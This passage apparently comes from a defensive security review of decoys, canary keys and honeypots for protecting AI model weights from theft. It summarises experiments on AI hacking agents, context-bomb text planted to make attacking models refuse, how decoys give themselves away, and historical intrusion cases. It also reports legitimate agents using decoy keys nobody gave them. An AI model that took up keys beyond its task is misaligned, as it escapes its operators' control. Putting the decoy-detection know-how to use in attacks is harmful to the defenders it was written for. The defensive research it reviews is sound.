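Ghifiardi concludes that closing the weakness prevented the thefts and that the decoy provided detection. That is a fair reading of the table, but the experiment could hardly have come out differently. The leak was the agent's only known way in, so once it was closed, a decoy had no thefts left to prevent. A real company has weaknesses it hasn't found, and an alert on one route might let defenders stop an intruder before they try another. A better test would leave a second, hidden weakness in both defended groups and count the thefts.

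The sample is also small. With no thefts in 20 sessions, the true theft rate could still be as high as 16%. A stronger model might have found another way in.

Ghifiardi's response times are more useful for planning a defence. In a test on Google Cloud, a client with a valid key logged in to a decoy, and the service was refusing its requests about 0.3 seconds after the login began. Another client kept working normally. When several AI agents attacked at once, three used the canary and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after the service gave it to them.

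The one-page plan for the invented theft sets a limit of ten minutes, which looks slow by comparison. But Ghifiardi's own gateway handled every request, so it could block a client without waiting for a cloud provider's logs.

### Can the agent still reach the real target?

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed a decoy address beside a web application's real flaw and used a language model to adapt the decoy's answers to the attacker's behaviour. The paper tested eight publicly available hacking agents, each with two models, and ran each pairing three times. The agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 with AgentTrap. Two of the agents accounted for six of the eight attacks prevented, and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded every time with two of the three agents that used it. AgentTrap also tried to trick agents into handing over their operators' keys, which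 worked in nine runs but raises legal questions.

The real flaw stayed open throughout that experiment and in the full AgentSnare system, which generates files, accounts and database records as an agent explores, and keeps track of them to keep its answers consistent. Yet none of the 60 combinations ended in a break-in, compared with 19 for an ordinary honeypot in the same position. The agents spent half their commands inside the decoy.

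The difficulty of the target probably explains much of the gap between the two results. With no defence in place, agents nearly always found AgentTrap's flaw, so a brief distraction made little difference. Agents failed more than half of AgentSnare's tasks even without a defence, and they had only 200 commands per attempt, so every command they used on the decoy reduced their chances. An attacker with more time and money might get further.

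Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, closed the route to the real target once they had identified an attacker. Their defence works like this:

1. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's code, predicts where it is weak, and plans false pages and keys.
2. A router passes each visitor's requests to the real application.
3. The router treats a visitor as an attacker if they open a false page, use a false key, or send an attack to one of the predicted weak points.
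4. From then on, it sends everything from that visitor to an isolated copy with different secrets.

On 40 tasks, each with a real published flaw, this cut Claude Opus 4.8's successes from 26 to five. A version with extra detection rules and new decoys added during the attack cut them to one, though the difference between five and one could be chance. Roh and colleagues also tested ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using by late August 2026. Its successes fell from 20 of 40 to none in 31 valid runs. On new tasks not used in the design, they fell from 15 of 20 to none.

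Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the copy. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, within half a minute, but an attacker could do harm before then.

Decoys account for only part of the result. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the basic defence, the router identified the attacker from an attack on a predicted weak point, which a conventional detector might also have caught. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with blocking the same visitors. Unlike blocking, a copy lets the defender keep watching the attacker, but in the hypothetical theft the copy would need a worthless 2-terabyte file in place of the checkpoint.

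The experiment also gave the attacker a separate connection, so the router did not have to identify which requests came from the same visitor. On a real service, an attacker who changed identity would start again as a new visitor.

### Text that makes an agent stop

Some decoys contain text meant to influence the attacking model, an idea that Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese explored in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024). These decoys exploit a basic weakness of language models, which do not firmly separate information from instructions. Britain's NCSC has warned that this weakness may never be fully fixable, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*.

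Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short passages on sensitive subjects that cause a model, or the company providing it, to refuse to continue. Tracebit hid one in a fake secret in an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Five models attacked the account in 152 runs, some with the decoy and some without. With the decoy, the share of runs that gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5% on average, and from 93% to zero for Claude Opus 4.8.

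Tracebit sells decoys and has added this one to its product, so it has an interest in the result. The effect is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the comparison group had no decoys at all, so the test can't separate the effect of the text from that of an ordinary false secret. More importantly, Tracebit didn't test models with their safety training removed. A team able to steal weights could run such a model on its own machines, and a trick that relies on refusals would probably fail against it.

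The alert doesn't depend on the agent refusing to continue. Every agent that completed an attack path in the account with the decoy also triggered an alert. A developer could therefore use text meant to make an agent refuse as an extra obstacle, as long as the rest of the plan works without it.

In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reported 773 further tests of nine techniques, most of them designed to waste an agent's time. This time the comparison group had ordinary canaries. With all nine techniques together, OpenAI's Astra took nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives. Individual techniques could backfire. A fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys led some agents to avoid those targets, but Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it.

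### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Successful attacks without the defence | With the defence | Could the agent still reach the real weakness? | Comparison with hardening or blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghifiardi, canary on the path | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | No | Yes, and hardening alone did as well |
| Roh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Until the router identified it | No |
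| AgentSnare | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 | Yes | No |
| AgentTrap | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 | Yes | No |
| Tracebit, administrator access | 57% | 5% | Yes, unless the model refused to continue | No |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tasks and definitions of success differ. A developer deciding whether to spend a week planting decoys or removing keys can get an answer only from Ghifiardi's experiment, in which hardening accounted for all of the prevention.

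Stronger models are generally harder to fool with false information. AgentTrap obtained keys far more often from the smaller of two DeepSeek models than from the larger one, and the Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials. Being hard to fool doesn't help an attacker once a router has cut off its access to the real application. It didn't help against Tracebit's text either. The two most capable attackers in that test, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never gained administrator access when the text was present.

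Evidence from real intrusions is too scarce to settle these differences. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, that decoys on the open internet mostly attract simple scripted bots. They argue that researchers should design honeypots for AI agents instead, because simple bots don't justify the cost of a language model and skilled people see through a honeypot that uses one.

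### Agents that expect decoys

AI agents can still fall for decoys when told to be suspicious. Roh and colleagues told the attackers in every run to distrust convenient shortcuts and check them. ARTEX still reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and five of those reports also called something else a decoy or trap. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

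AgentSnare also held up against an agent built to look for deception. That agent broke into three of 15 applications when they were undefended and none when AgentSnare protected them, but with only three break-ins to prevent, the test could not show a large effect.

Other work favours the attacker. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) found that attacking agents can use their suspicion that a target is a honeypot to decide which targets deserve more effort. Unmodified, off-the-shelf honeypots are probably the easiest to detect, because an agent can check for their known signs with little effort. This is another reason to create canary keys in a cloud account that the developer already uses for ordinary work.

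Decoys can also help identify the model behind an agent. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built false services that require the agent to write something, such as a note explaining a system change, before they release anything valuable. Models have recognisable writing habits, and some also give their name when the service asks for it. Using both clues, the researchers picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing was still useful evidence.

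A developer could use this to judge whether two break-ins involved the same model, but a match wouldn't show who was responsible, because many attackers may use that model.

### Legitimate agents that take the bait

AI agents make innocent use of a canary key more likely. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still opened the debug page, used the canary key it found there, and lost its access. In another test, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait but did not use it.

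Two tests are too few to show how common this is, but even a low rate would matter at a company that uses agents heavily. Suppose a developer's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 ends with an agent trying a decoy key. That would add about 36 false alarms a year, nearly twice the 20 in the earlier example of a company with 200 decoys.

Roh and colleagues got better results with harmless software. In 117 runs, an automated visitor that followed links through each application never ended up on the copy. But it didn't log in, search or upload anything, so it was a much easier case than a coding agent looking for a way to finish its task.

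Text designed to stop an attacker's models could also stop the company's own. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the company doesn't use. It also argues that an agent fixing a fault will usually read one secret, while an attacker reads them all. That seems reasonable for narrow repairs, but an agent asked to audit every secret would read the decoy too.

A developer can reduce these false alarms by giving each agent its own identity and a short-lived key for its task, and telling it not to use other credentials it finds. The alert will then show which agent used the canary and what it was working on. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, like the 15-minute block in the experiments. In the invented theft, software could pause a known internal agent while somebody reads its records, but revoke a researcher's session immediately.

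Some of these alarms are useful even when there is no intruder. An agent that picks up a decoy key nobody gave it has exceeded its authority and might do the same with a real key. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) reports that honeytokens can help detect and stop agents that exceed the scope of their task.

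## How many decoys should a defender plant, and how convincing must they be?

A few decoys are usually enough to catch an intruder who tries keys at random, as long as the defender has removed most of the real keys. How convincing the decoys must be depends on how hard it is for the intruder to check a key without setting off an alarm. The theory is fairly simple, but most of its inputs are guesses, so it is better for comparing plans than for calculating an exact number of decoys.

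### What chance alone gives

Suppose the researcher's files in the invented theft contain 40 real secrets and 10 decoys that look just like them. The intruder picks five of the 50 at random and tries them. The chance that all five are real is C(40, 5) ÷ C(50, 5), where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from n. This is 658,008 ÷ 2,118,760, or 31%, so the chance of trying at least one decoy is 69%.

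| Real secrets | Decoys | Chance that five random picks include a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 46% |
| 40 | 10 | 69% |
| 40 | 20 | 88% |
| 40 | 40 | 97% |
| 20 | 10 | 89% |
| 10 | 3 | 80% |

Each extra decoy helps less than the one before. Going from 20 decoys to 40 adds only nine percentage points but roughly doubles the accidental touches that somebody has to investigate. Removing 20 real secrets helps about as much as planting 10 more decoys.

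The 69% figure is a favourable estimate for the defender, because the chance that the first pick is a decoy is only 20%. Alerts can also fail, and *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a paper on detecting AI agents that leak credentials, allows for missed detections in a similar calculation. If one alert in ten failed at random, the 69% would fall to 64%.

The weakest assumption is that the intruder picks at random. Someone who already knows which key to use will ignore the rest, much as the AI agent in Ghifiardi's first test did. Against an intruder with a specific target, the defender should count only the decoys that could pass for the key the intruder wants. If one real key and four decoys all appear to open the checkpoint storage, an intruder who can't tell them apart will pick a decoy first 80% of the time.

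### When is a key worth trying?

An intruder who suspects decoys may decide not to try a key at all. Let V be what they gain from using a real key, L what they lose by using a decoy (the stolen session, for example), and p the chance that a key is real. Trying it is worthwhile if

p × V > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as saying that the ratio of decoys to real keys is below V ÷ L. With V = 100 and L = 25, the limit is four decoys for every real key. With 40 real keys, the intruder would keep trying them until the defender had planted 160 decoys.

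A defender who wants decoys to trigger alarms should stay below this limit, while one who wants to scare intruders away from the keys has to exceed it. Scaring them away is unrealistic for model weights. If a checkpoint is worth $100 million to an intruder and being discovered would cost them $1 million, the defender would need more than 100 decoys for each real key.

### When is a key worth checking?

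The intruder can also check a key before using it. Suppose a check costs c, always gives the right answer and doesn't alert the defender. Without it, the intruder gets pV − (1 − p)L by using the key or nothing by leaving it, whichever is better. With it, they use only real keys and get pV, minus the cost of the check. The difference, before subtracting c, is what the check is worth:

value of a check = the smaller of pV and (1 − p)L

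When decoys are rare, the check saves the intruder from an occasional loss, so it is worth (1 − p)L. When decoys are very common, the intruder would leave the key alone without a check, so the check is worth the occasional gain, pV. Both values are 20 at four decoys per real key, where p = 0.2. At that ratio, the intruder also does equally well by using an unchecked key or leaving it. A defender who plants decoys up to the limit therefore gives the intruder the strongest reason to check.

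Gans's *Calibrated Bait* (2026) groups its results by the cost of checking. This section uses the same division, again with V = 100 and L = 25.

| Cost of a check | Intruder uses keys unchecked | Intruder checks first | Intruder leaves the keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 | Below 4 decoys per real key | Never | Above 4 |
| 10 | Below 0.67 | 0.67 to 9 | Above 9 |
| 5 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 19 | Above 19 |
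| 1 | Below 0.04 | 0.04 to 99 | Above 99 |

In the original example, with 10 decoys and 40 real secrets (a ratio of 0.25), the decoys work as an alarm only if the intruder loses more than 5 by making a silent check, a fifth of what they lose by using a decoy. With one decoy per real secret, the loss from a check would have to exceed 12.5. So the more decoys a defender plants, the more convincing they have to be.

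Checking also makes alerts a poor measure of the number of attacks. Suppose 100 intruders each find one key and a check costs 10.

| Decoys per real key | What the intruders do | Alerts | Real keys used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Use the key unchecked | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | Check first | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | Check first | 0 | 20 |
| 19 | Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows all have no alerts, but the intruders use anywhere from 50 stolen keys to none. A security team whose alerts stopped after it planted more decoys could not tell from the alerts alone whether it had deterred the intruders or taught them to check for decoys. Even in the last row, the intruders may have found a way in that needs no key.

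### Checks that sometimes give the wrong answer

In practice, checks make mistakes. Suppose a check recognises 90% of real keys as real and 70% of decoys as decoys. With one decoy for every four real keys, a key that the check labels a decoy still has a 36% chance of being real. At V = 100 and L = 25, that key is still worth trying, so the check doesn't change the intruder's decision and isn't worth running. With four decoys for every real key, the same check is worth 12 to the intruder, compared with 20 for a perfect one.

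An intruder's imperfect check can help the defender. At nine decoys per real key, an intruder who can't check leaves every key alone and sets off no alarm. With an easy check of this quality, they would use any key that passed, and three quarters of those would be decoys. Whether this helps depends on how much the defender values an alert compared with the loss of a real key.

*Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) studies a general version of this problem, in which the attacker detects deception with some probability. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) summarises later findings that the ability to detect honeypots always helps the attacker, but under some conditions also helps the defender.

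Checking for decoys also takes time that the intruder could spend on something else. Xie and colleagues model an attacker with a fixed budget of tokens to divide between gathering evidence about each machine and trying to break in, so each check leaves fewer tokens for the break-in.

### What makes a silent check cheap

A defender should worry mainly about checks that set off no alarm, such as reading the account number encoded in an AWS key.

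*Caught in the Act(ivation)* lists four features that can give away decoy credentials made from a template: the opening characters, the checksum, the length and how random the text looks. The paper's remedy is to learn the character patterns of each type of real credential and generate decoys from them, with some noise added so that no single real credential has much influence on the results.

An intruder can recognise decoy storage by its name, size or access history. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) identifies two further clues that an intruder with a valid login could probably use: several decoys created at nearly the same time, and unusual settings for things like tags and old versions. The paper doesn't measure how well any of these clues works. Its recommendations include changing the contents regularly and using several kinds of decoy, so that an intruder has to recognise all of them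 to stay hidden.

The last recommendation has a good mathematical basis. Suppose the 10 decoys in the original example are all different and the intruder recognises five. Five random picks from the other 45 items would include a decoy 46% of the time. Now suppose all 10 come from one template, which the intruder has a 50% chance of recognising. If the intruder recognises it, the decoys are useless. Otherwise, the chance of picking a decoy is the original 69%, so the average is 34%. The intruder recognises five decoys on average in both cases, but the shared flaw makes the defence considerably weaker.

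### Two models of the contest

In the calculations so far, the defender sets a ratio and the intruder reacts to it. In game theory, each side chooses its strategy by anticipating the other's. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

In *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (2011), Carroll and Grosu used a signalling game, in which one player knows something that the other has to infer from what the first player shows. In *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (2012), Píbil, Lisý and colleagues asked how valuable each honeypot should look.

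| | Carroll and Grosu | Píbil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's choice | Make each system look real or look like a honeypot | Choose the apparent value of each honeypot |
| What the attacker knows | How each system looks, and how common honeypots are | The apparent value of every server, and the number of honeypots |
| Payoffs | The attacker gains from real systems and wastes effort on honeypots | The attacker gains a real server's value, or nothing from a honeypot, and the defender loses the same amount |
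| Equilibrium | Both sides do their best given beliefs that follow from the signals | Both sides choose at random, with carefully set probabilities |

In Carroll and Grosu's model, the defender can disguise honeypots as real systems and real systems as honeypots. Pawlick and colleagues explain that no equilibrium fully separates the two, because the defender never wants to reveal which is which. In some equilibria, all systems look the same, and the attacker can judge only by the overall share of honeypots, as in the V ÷ L calculation. In others, the signals partly reveal which systems are real. In a later model, disguises have a cost, and full separation occurs under some conditions, because a defender won't disguise a system when the cost exceeds the benefit.

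Píbil and colleagues criticise the earlier signalling model for letting the defender decide what a probe reveals, whether or not it is true. A rational attacker would then ignore the probe. In their own model, a probe correctly identifies a real server 90% of the time and a honeypot 70% of the time, the same rates as in the example of an imperfect check.

The smallest version of their game can be solved by hand. In it, a network has one real server, equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and the defender adds one honeypot.

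- Without the honeypot, the attacker gains 1.5 on average.
- If the honeypot always looks like a 2, the attacker gains 1. When they see a 1 and a 2, they know the 1 is real, and when they see two 2s, they have to guess.
- If the honeypot copies the real server's value, the attacker always has to guess and gains 0.75. No other strategy does better for the defender.

The most tempting decoy is therefore not the best one, because a clever attacker will suspect it. Píbil and colleagues found the same in networks of five real servers. When every honeypot imitated the most valuable type of server, adding more than one brought almost no benefit. With the equilibrium strategy, each added honeypot further reduced the attacker's gains. That strategy gave honeypots a mix of apparent values, rarely the lowest, in proportions that changed little as the number of honeypots grew. The strategy used the highest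 value more often when the attacker had three probes.

This suggests that a developer's decoy checkpoint should resemble the real ones around it, perhaps by looking like one from an ordinary recent training run. A file that looks more important than anything else in storage may put off the most careful thieves.

### Repeated play, attack routes and mistakes

Pawlick and colleagues reviewed 24 articles and sorted them into six types of deception. Both models above belong to the type they call "honey-x", in which the two sides interact only once. Few of the articles covered longer contests, partly because they are hard to analyse.

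Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, let both sides learn by responding in each round to what the other has done so far. They proved that play settles on the best equilibrium for the defender if the share of honeypots is close enough to its optimum, with a small adjustment.

They also assume that real machines can't change how active they look, which is realistic because they have work to do. If only half the real machines look busy and every honeypot does, a busy machine is more likely to be fake. In their formula, this halves the earlier example's limit from four decoys per real machine to two. Above the limit, honeypots do better if some look quiet.

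Other models represent an attack as a route of several steps. Pawlick and colleagues describe one from 2015 in which the defender places honeypots in a network and the attacker plans a route through it, knowing how many honeypots there are but not which machines they are. In *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games*, Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2016) argue that many existing tools ignore how attackers adapt to new defences.

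*Game Petri Nets* (2026) uses such a model to compare decoys with blocking outbound connections. Decoys make theft less attractive, but in the paper's example the attacker still gets the real data out three quarters of the time. Blocking outbound connections makes that outcome impossible whatever the attacker prefers, although it also stops legitimate transfers. For model weights, this is a strong reason to limit outbound traffic before adjusting the number of decoys.

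Attackers also make mistakes. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) replaces the perfectly rational attacker with one who usually picks better targets but sometimes picks worse ones. The chance of choosing a target is proportional to e^(λU), where U is what the attacker expects to gain from it and λ measures how reliably they choose the better target. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches perfect rationality.

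In simulations of an eight-machine network, putting all the deception on the most valuable target was the worst strategy, scoring −107 for the defender. Spreading it at random scored −87, and the two optimised strategies scored about −49 and −50.

Rahman and colleagues also show that models with a perfectly rational attacker overstate security when several targets are equally attractive, because the attacker in these models usually picks the one the defender would prefer. In one 16-machine game, the strategy designed for a perfectly rational attacker was predicted to score −63 but scored about −80 against attackers who chose among equal targets at random. A company with five copies of the same checkpoint can't count on a thief choosing the best-defended copy.

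The paper's headline claim, that planning for an imperfect attacker improves results by 46% to 175%, needs more caution. Those figures come from separate tests with rescaled payoffs. In another version of the 16-machine game, the average improvement was only 0.19 points on a score of about −77.

### Do the models describe real intruders?

The biggest problem is that nobody knows V, L or c. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) criticises signalling models for using arbitrary payoffs, not directly tied to financial losses or standard scores for software flaws, and for relying on fixed probabilities instead of live security data.

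Small changes in the assumptions can change the limit greatly. In the example with 40 real keys, the limit was 160 decoys if every key opened the checkpoint storage. If only one key did and the intruder couldn't tell which, the average value of a real key would fall from 100 to 2.5, and the limit would fall to four decoys. Both situations are plausible, and a defender may not know which one the intruder assumes.

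The models also leave out much of the purpose of decoys. In the game that Píbil and colleagues solved, the attacker chooses only one server, and choosing a honeypot only loses them the chance to attack something else. The defender's payoff doesn't include the value of the alert. A real intruder can try several keys, and an alert from the first decoy may let the defender protect everything else.

A model that assumes a rational attacker can still be useful against an irrational one. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Pawlick and colleagues add that many models assume the attacker knows the defender's strategy, so the guarantee still holds if the strategy leaks. But the guarantee covers only the payoffs in the model, and it fails if the intruder has a route that the model omits.

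People and AI agents don't always behave as the theory predicts. Human red-teamers who were warned about decoys made less progress instead of avoiding them. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), an AI agent that knew a program might contain planted false flaws still confirmed 37% fewer real ones than it did without the decoys. Having to check for decoys seems to hinder even an attacker who expects them.

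There are almost no field tests of the theory. Pawlick and colleagues had trouble finding successful uses of game theory in computer security, although they note that Los Angeles International Airport used it to plan security. Companies may have kept some uses private. Píbil and colleagues limited their experiments to ten machines because the calculation grows exponentially with the size of the network.

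### Advice that survives the doubts

Removing real secrets is good advice under almost any assumptions. If an intruder picks at random, three decoys among 10 secrets work better than 10 decoys among 40. If the intruder knows exactly which key to use, removing secrets has at least left fewer keys that could be the right one.

The exact number of decoys matters much less. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) calculates how many honeypots to use for detecting insiders at the lowest expected cost. In one case, using eight rather than nine changes the expected cost by only 0.0079, in a model with unit costs of 100 and 10. Given how uncertain the inputs are, a team should plant a few decoys in each place an intruder is likely to search, and add more only if it can still investigate every alarm.

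Decoys should look like ordinary members of the group they sit in, and they shouldn't all come from one template. A defender can follow this advice without knowing V or L. A team can easily test its decoys by giving a mixed list of real and false keys to a colleague who doesn't know which are which, and asking them to sort it without using any of the keys. If the colleague does much better than chance, the decoys need more work.

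## When is it better to watch an intruder than to evict them?

Watching an intruder makes sense only while they can't reach anything the defender must not lose and the defender expects to learn something it will act on. An AI developer should therefore evict an intruder who can reach a real checkpoint, although it may be able to keep watching the same person inside a decoy account. In the two best-known successes, the defenders had little of their own to lose on the machines they watched.

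### The Cuckoo's Egg

In August 1986 Clifford Stoll was an astronomer who also managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory (LBL), a Californian research institute that did no classified work. In C-SPAN's *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), an interview about his book of the same name, he recalls that one computer's accounting records were off by 75 cents. He thought a large error would have had a simple explanation, but one this small was worth investigating. Stoll (1988) explains in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* that somebody had added a user account without a billing address. Soon afterwards the US National Computer Security Center reported that someone from LBL had tried to break into one of its machines.

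The lab deleted the account, but an intruder was still acting as a system manager. Staff captured every keystroke by connecting printers and recorders to the incoming lines. Because this equipment was outside the computers, even an intruder with full control of them couldn't detect it. Within days the printouts showed him using a bug in a text editor to gain a system manager's powers. He then attacked military computers from LBL, searching them for words like "nuclear" and "sdi".

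Stoll told C-SPAN that when he called the FBI's Oakland office, the agent asked how much money he had lost and, on hearing the answer, told him to go away. The FBI advised changing the passwords and cutting the intruder off, but LBL decided to keep watching.

Once the staff knew which accounts the intruder had stolen, they set up a computer to watch the lines for those account names and call a pager when one appeared. An operator could disconnect him if he began deleting files, or add noise to the line if he started to download something sensitive. The noise looked like an ordinary network fault. The intruder also read LBL's email, so staff discussed him by telephone and planted a few false messages to reassure him.

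Tracing him was slow. Technicians followed the connection to a telephone line in Oakland and from there to a defence contractor in Virginia, whose modems he was using to dial out. After the contractor closed that route, he returned by other routes, which led to two German universities and a dial-up modem in another German city. His sessions usually lasted only a few minutes, too short for technicians to find the telephone he was calling from.

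Stoll and his colleagues therefore gave him something long to read. They invented a project, SDINET, and filled an obscure computer with memos about how computers would support the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme. Only the files' owner and a system manager could open them, and an alarm reported anyone who did. The files also included a mailing list and form letters in which a fictitious secretary offered to send more documents by post.

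The intruder found the false files and spent more than an hour reading them, and the technicians completed the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the secretary asking for classified information and a place on the mailing list. Her name appeared only in the false files, so the letter was good evidence that the intruder had passed on their contents. LBL left that part of the investigation to the FBI.

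The intruder was Markus Hess, a 26-year-old West German programmer. Stoll told C-SPAN that Hess had sold stolen information to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, for $20,000 to $30,000 a year. Hess was awaiting trial for espionage when Stoll gave the interview, in December 1989.

### What the watching cost

Over about ten months, LBL watched Hess attack some 450 computers and get into more than 30. He copied unclassified summaries of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe, and accidentally caused a physics experiment to lose data. Before LBL noticed him, he had entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment, where Stoll thinks he could have seriously injured a patient. Stoll estimates that the computer and network time, together with the work of tracking him, cost over $100,000.

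Stoll had good reasons for accepting these drawbacks. LBL couldn't be sure of removing the intruder, who was very patient. On one machine he created an account and left it alone for six months. On another he hid programs that gave him control almost a year later, after the managers had fixed the original flaw. Rebuilding every system at LBL and changing every password overnight was impractical with more than a thousand users. Evicting him would also have done little to protect the military network, because he had other ways in, and LBL would no longer have been able to see whom he was targeting or warn them.

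Most of this argument depends on the intruder having used LBL as a stepping stone to other organisations' files. Those organisations bore much of the risk while LBL watched. An AI developer that watched an intruder near its weights would be risking its own most valuable file, and it couldn't recall a stolen copy even if it traced the intruder.

The argument about hidden ways back in does apply to weight theft. A developer that cancels one stolen session and declares the incident over may face the same intruder six months later.

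### Berferd and the problem of containment

*An Evening with Berferd* describes how Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories tried to watch an intruder away from real systems. In January 1991, the intruder tried to use an old flaw in mail software to get the password file from AT&T's internet gateway. The gateway no longer had the flaw, but Cheswick sent a false password file.

Five days later the intruder tried to add an account for himself. Cheswick didn't want to let him in, so he imitated a badly run and extremely slow computer by hand, improvising its behaviour to keep the intruder busy while Stanford University, whose machines the attack came through, traced the connection. Cheswick gave up after midnight. At 1:55 a.m. the intruder, perhaps trying to cover his tracks, sent a command to delete every file on the machine. It had no effect because the gateway only recorded his commands,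 but the same command had worked on other organisations' computers.

Cheswick and his colleagues then built the Jail, a closed-off part of a real computer that had tempting files but lacked the programs that would have revealed what it was. On 1 May the intruder used it to attack about a hundred other sites. He didn't break into any of them, and only three noticed. When their security staff called, Cheswick explained that he could log the attacks and share the records. They asked him to leave the Jail open, but management had him close it two days later.

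The trace led to the Netherlands, where hacking was then legal, and the Dutch telephone company refused to continue the trace. Wietse Venema, a researcher at Eindhoven University, identified the intruder by investigating a local group of hackers. But the authorities couldn't prosecute the intruder, so knowing his name and address was of limited use.

Cheswick concludes that the Jail was "not worth the effort" because it was hard to build and never quite secure. He recommends a throwaway machine with real flaws, monitored from a second machine with its transmit wire cut so it can't send anything. His colleague Steve Bellovin built a sacrificial machine, but they never lured anyone interesting to it.

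Cheswick put much less of his employer's network at risk than Stoll did, but he still gave the intruder a base for attacking other people. He also spent a lot of his own time. At one point he hoped to waste more of the intruder's time than his own, and he admits that he failed.

### Honeynets and honeytokens

The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, put containing an intruder ahead of recording what they do. Its *Know Your Enemy* (2005) calls the first "Data Control", which limits what the intruder can do to anyone else, and the second "Data Capture". It recommends several layers of control, such as a limit on outgoing connections, a filter that stops attacks, and a cap on bandwidth. If any of these fails, perhaps because a disk fills up, the system should block all outgoing traffic.

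Blocking everything from the start would be safer still, but an intruder would probably notice. CSO Magazine (2003) warned that a typical hacker who recognised such a trap would wipe the disk and never return. The Project's slides for Black Hat (2003), a security conference, describe a second generation of honeynets that identify an attack and alter its data instead of blocking the connection, so the attack fails but the intruder can still connect to the internet.

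The Honeynet Project accepts that these controls can't eliminate the risk. It wants a trained person to watch in real time whenever an intruder gets in, and to shut the honeynet down if necessary. It also admits that very few of its honeynets had caught advanced attackers, because most were ordinary machines with no apparent value. A decoy storage account at a leading AI company would have more obvious appeal, at least to someone already inside the network.

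Honeytokens let a defender detect an intruder without hosting one. Augusto Paes de Barros suggested the term on a mailing list in February 2003, asking why defenders should use only computers and networks as decoys when they could also use accounts and documents. Lance Spitzner, a leading member of the Honeynet Project, replied in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS* (2003) that he had never thought of this. He then popularised the idea in Symantec's *Honeytokens* (2003), where he noted that Stoll had already done much the same thing with his false files.

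One of Spitzner's examples combines the two kinds of decoy. A fake email to a company's finance chief contains a login for a finance server that is really a honeypot. Anyone who uses the login reveals that they have read the email, and the files they open on the server show what they are looking for.

### Two pieces of intelligence or forty

MITRE has published results from nine of its own operations that aimed to draw out intruders' methods. Before engaging the intruders, MITRE detected about two "indicators of compromise" per operation, meaning traces such as a malicious file or internet address. After engaging them, it collected 40 new pieces of intelligence per operation on average.

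The difference is large, but a before-and-after comparison is a poor measure of the benefit of engagement, because an intruder who spends longer in a network leaves more traces whatever the defender does. The two counts may also measure different things, since one covers only initial indicators and the other covers any piece of intelligence. Pieces of intelligence also differ in value, and forty file names from one malicious program would be worth much less than one password the intruder had stolen from a real system.

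MITRE's summary doesn't give the number of staff hours or how many of the 40 pieces helped to stop an attack. A fairer test would compare a team using a decoy network with a team that spent the same number of hours examining the malware and searching the real network. The figures do support the modest claim that defenders can record more when an intruder has more to explore.

### Sophos and the Pacific Rim attackers

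A more recent case has clearer evidence of useful intelligence. Sophos sells firewalls, devices that filter traffic between a company's network and the internet. In Sophos' *Hunter Versus Spy* (2024) it announced that it had spent five years countering several state-linked groups in China that attacked such devices. Sophos' *Pacific Rim Timeline* (2024) gives the sequence for 2020:

1. In April, attackers used an unknown flaw to install malware on customers' firewalls. Sophos released a fix the next day, which also made the firewalls send it more information about their own activity.
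2. By combining this information with trial licence records, Sophos found firewalls in the Chinese city of Chengdu that somebody seemed to be using to develop attacks.
3. On 9 July, after taking legal advice, Sophos put hidden monitoring software on one of these devices. On 27 July it put the software on several more.
4. The software quickly revealed a new attack that gave full control of a firewall. The next day Sophos found that attackers had already used it against a law firm and an IT company.
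5. On 30 July Sophos released a fix for all vulnerable devices. It included several minor repairs to hide the important one, because the attackers were reading its support pages.

Sophos learned something it would have struggled to find otherwise and acted on it in three days. Waiting longer might have revealed more about the attackers, but it would have left customers exposed to an attack Sophos knew about.

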